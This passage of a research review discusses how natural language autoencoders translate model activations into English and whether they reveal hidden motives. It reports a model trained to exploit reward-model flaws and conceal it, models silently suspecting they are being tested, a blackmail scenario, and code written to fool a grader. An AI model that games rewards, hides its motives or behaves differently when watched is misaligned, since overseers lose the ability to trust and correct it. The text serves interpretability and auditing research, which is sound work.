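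A human reader would have less information than this judge, which could compare its reconstruction with the real activation. Light, harmless paraphrases increased the error by an average of 1.78 degrees, and falsifying a single claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. The NLA's error was already about 22 degrees before either change.

One weakness of the test is that it assumes the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same Qwen model to be unsupported or contradicted. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, and nobody knows whether the reconstructor would do better or worse with claims about the model's intentions.

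When a model from outside the pair reworded the explanations without changing their meaning, the reconstructor usually rebuilt almost the same activation, which is some evidence against a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same when they paraphrased explanations or translated them into French.

### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Editing an explanation and using the edit to change what the model does gives better evidence about meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model had started the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

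The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words too, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

This might only show that the added numbers make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the model's instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and again added the resulting difference. Although the edit did not tell the model to write an odd number, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change. The result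 is fragile because the model's choice depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

These experiments are evidence against a code in which "dogs" means baking, because with such a code, changing "dogs" to "trains" would not push the model towards trains. For the words tested here, the reconstructor's English seems to match the model's.

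Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular output, and that all three could respond the same way. They still propose using the method routinely. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

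### A Russian answer to an English prompt

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's explanations had referred to Russian from early in the prompt, before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

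The researchers suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a foreign prompt with a reply in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The data exist independently of the NLA, so this confirms the lead it provided. A verbalizer that merely tended to mention foreign languages would also have been unlikely to name the right language in all five conversations.

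In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) question how much the NLA was needed. They described this behaviour and three others from the same paper to Claude Opus without giving the causes, and it could guess each one. An investigator might therefore have thought of the faulty training data without the NLA. But the early references to Russian gave the researchers a reason to pursue this cause over other possible ones, which a guess from the behaviour alone would not have done.

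### Signs that a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would and may not mention its suspicion. To look for such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses. They counted a conversation as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test or benchmark.

Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, although it never said it suspected this. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users. The comparison with ordinary conversations is essential because the counting rule multiplies false alarms. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations would count as aware.

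The measure also changed as expected when the researchers intervened. It rose when they changed the model's activations by adding numbers associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted those numbers. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it must be a belief about being tested. It could encode how artificial a prompt sounds or how a benchmark is formatted, and rewriting the prompts would change those too. The researchers' criteria allow this reading, since they counted an explanation as showing test awareness if it noted that a task was consistent with the SWE-bench format, and recognising that format doesn't require a belief about being tested.

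The suspicion of a test could also come from the verbalizer, which might recover enough of the prompt from the activation to recognise a typical safety test even if the target model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this less likely than with a follow-up question to the model, because the verbalizer receives only one activation instead of the whole conversation. The experiment with added numbers leaves the prompt unchanged, but those numbers came from prompts that told the model it was being tested, so the experiment shows that the verbalizer can detect the idea of a test when someone has added it.

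As with activation oracles, an explanation's failure to mention a thought does little to prove that the model didn't have it. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it wrote down its suspicions more often than the NLA measure detected them. The explanations did not mention these suspicions even at tokens next to the written statements.

### Finding a hidden motive

NLAs have also helped in an audit where the researchers knew the answer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The model learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. A Claude-based auditing agent had to discover the common motive behind the resulting quirks.

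Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had also learned about the invented study and might have mentioned reward models whatever activation it received. There is some evidence against this, since an NLA that the researchers trained on a later layer often mentioned individual quirks but did not mention reward models. A more direct control would give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. The mention of reward models is useful to an auditor either way, because it reveals what the model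 has learned. But only a mention that depends on the activation would show that the model was representing the motive as it wrote the recipe.

### Knowledge that the model does not report

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for facts that a model picks up from a text but can't state when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text itself or NLA explanations of its own activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 question wordings.

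This is some of the best evidence that NLAs can do more than recover the input. If the explanations had contained only fragments of the text, the full text should have been at least as helpful. But the initial guesses in this study came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model than Qwen, and may have taught the verbalizer to use clues in the text that Qwen misses when asked directly. The text did contain such clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Training another copy of Qwen to write the same guesses from the text, without activations, would help show whether the advantage came from the activations or from training on Sonnet's guesses.

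Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a summary of activations from earlier in the text. This helped because some information is easier to read from other layers. For example, the ordinary NLA detected some models' secret words more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on.

For the last 50 steps of training, they also used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by making vague claims. The reward had no effect on claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them.

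Longer training did not always help. All scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model might have used to solve mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Information that matters to an auditor may contribute little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer may replace it with information that contributes more.

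One score measured whether an explanation could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. This score hardly changed after those first steps, whatever the researchers did to the NLA.

### Predicting what the model would do

Karvonen and colleagues tested such questions on a much larger scale. Their program, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and changes the prompt to discover what causes it. In one case, Google's Gemma had to explain a function whose two inputs were called "max" and "min". It said the function returned values from 2 to 9, but the real range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, and in 1 of 30 when the inputs were renamed "a" and "b".

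The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

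The tools influenced individual predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. For the function with misleading names, the NLA's output mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped Claude predict that the names were to blame. Other outputs misled Claude or missed the relevant information.

The NLA's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. In cases where changing the prompt altered the behaviour, the output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does.

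A plausible explanation for the contrast with the audit is that a model trained to keep a secret may represent something that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for concepts that seem out of place. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know which part mattered.

In an accompanying blog post, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic mostly uses these tools to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly. Anthropic's reports also tend to make claims about what a model believed, not about what it would have done otherwise. But a report that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues would treat such causal claims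 as only suggestive until the tools do better on questions with checkable answers.

They leave open why the causal link is missing. If the activations contain it but the verbalizer leaves it out, training on examples from CHIVE might help. If the activations don't contain the reasons for the model's behaviour, no verbalizer can read them from the activations, and researchers would have to study the model's parameters or the connections between its components instead.
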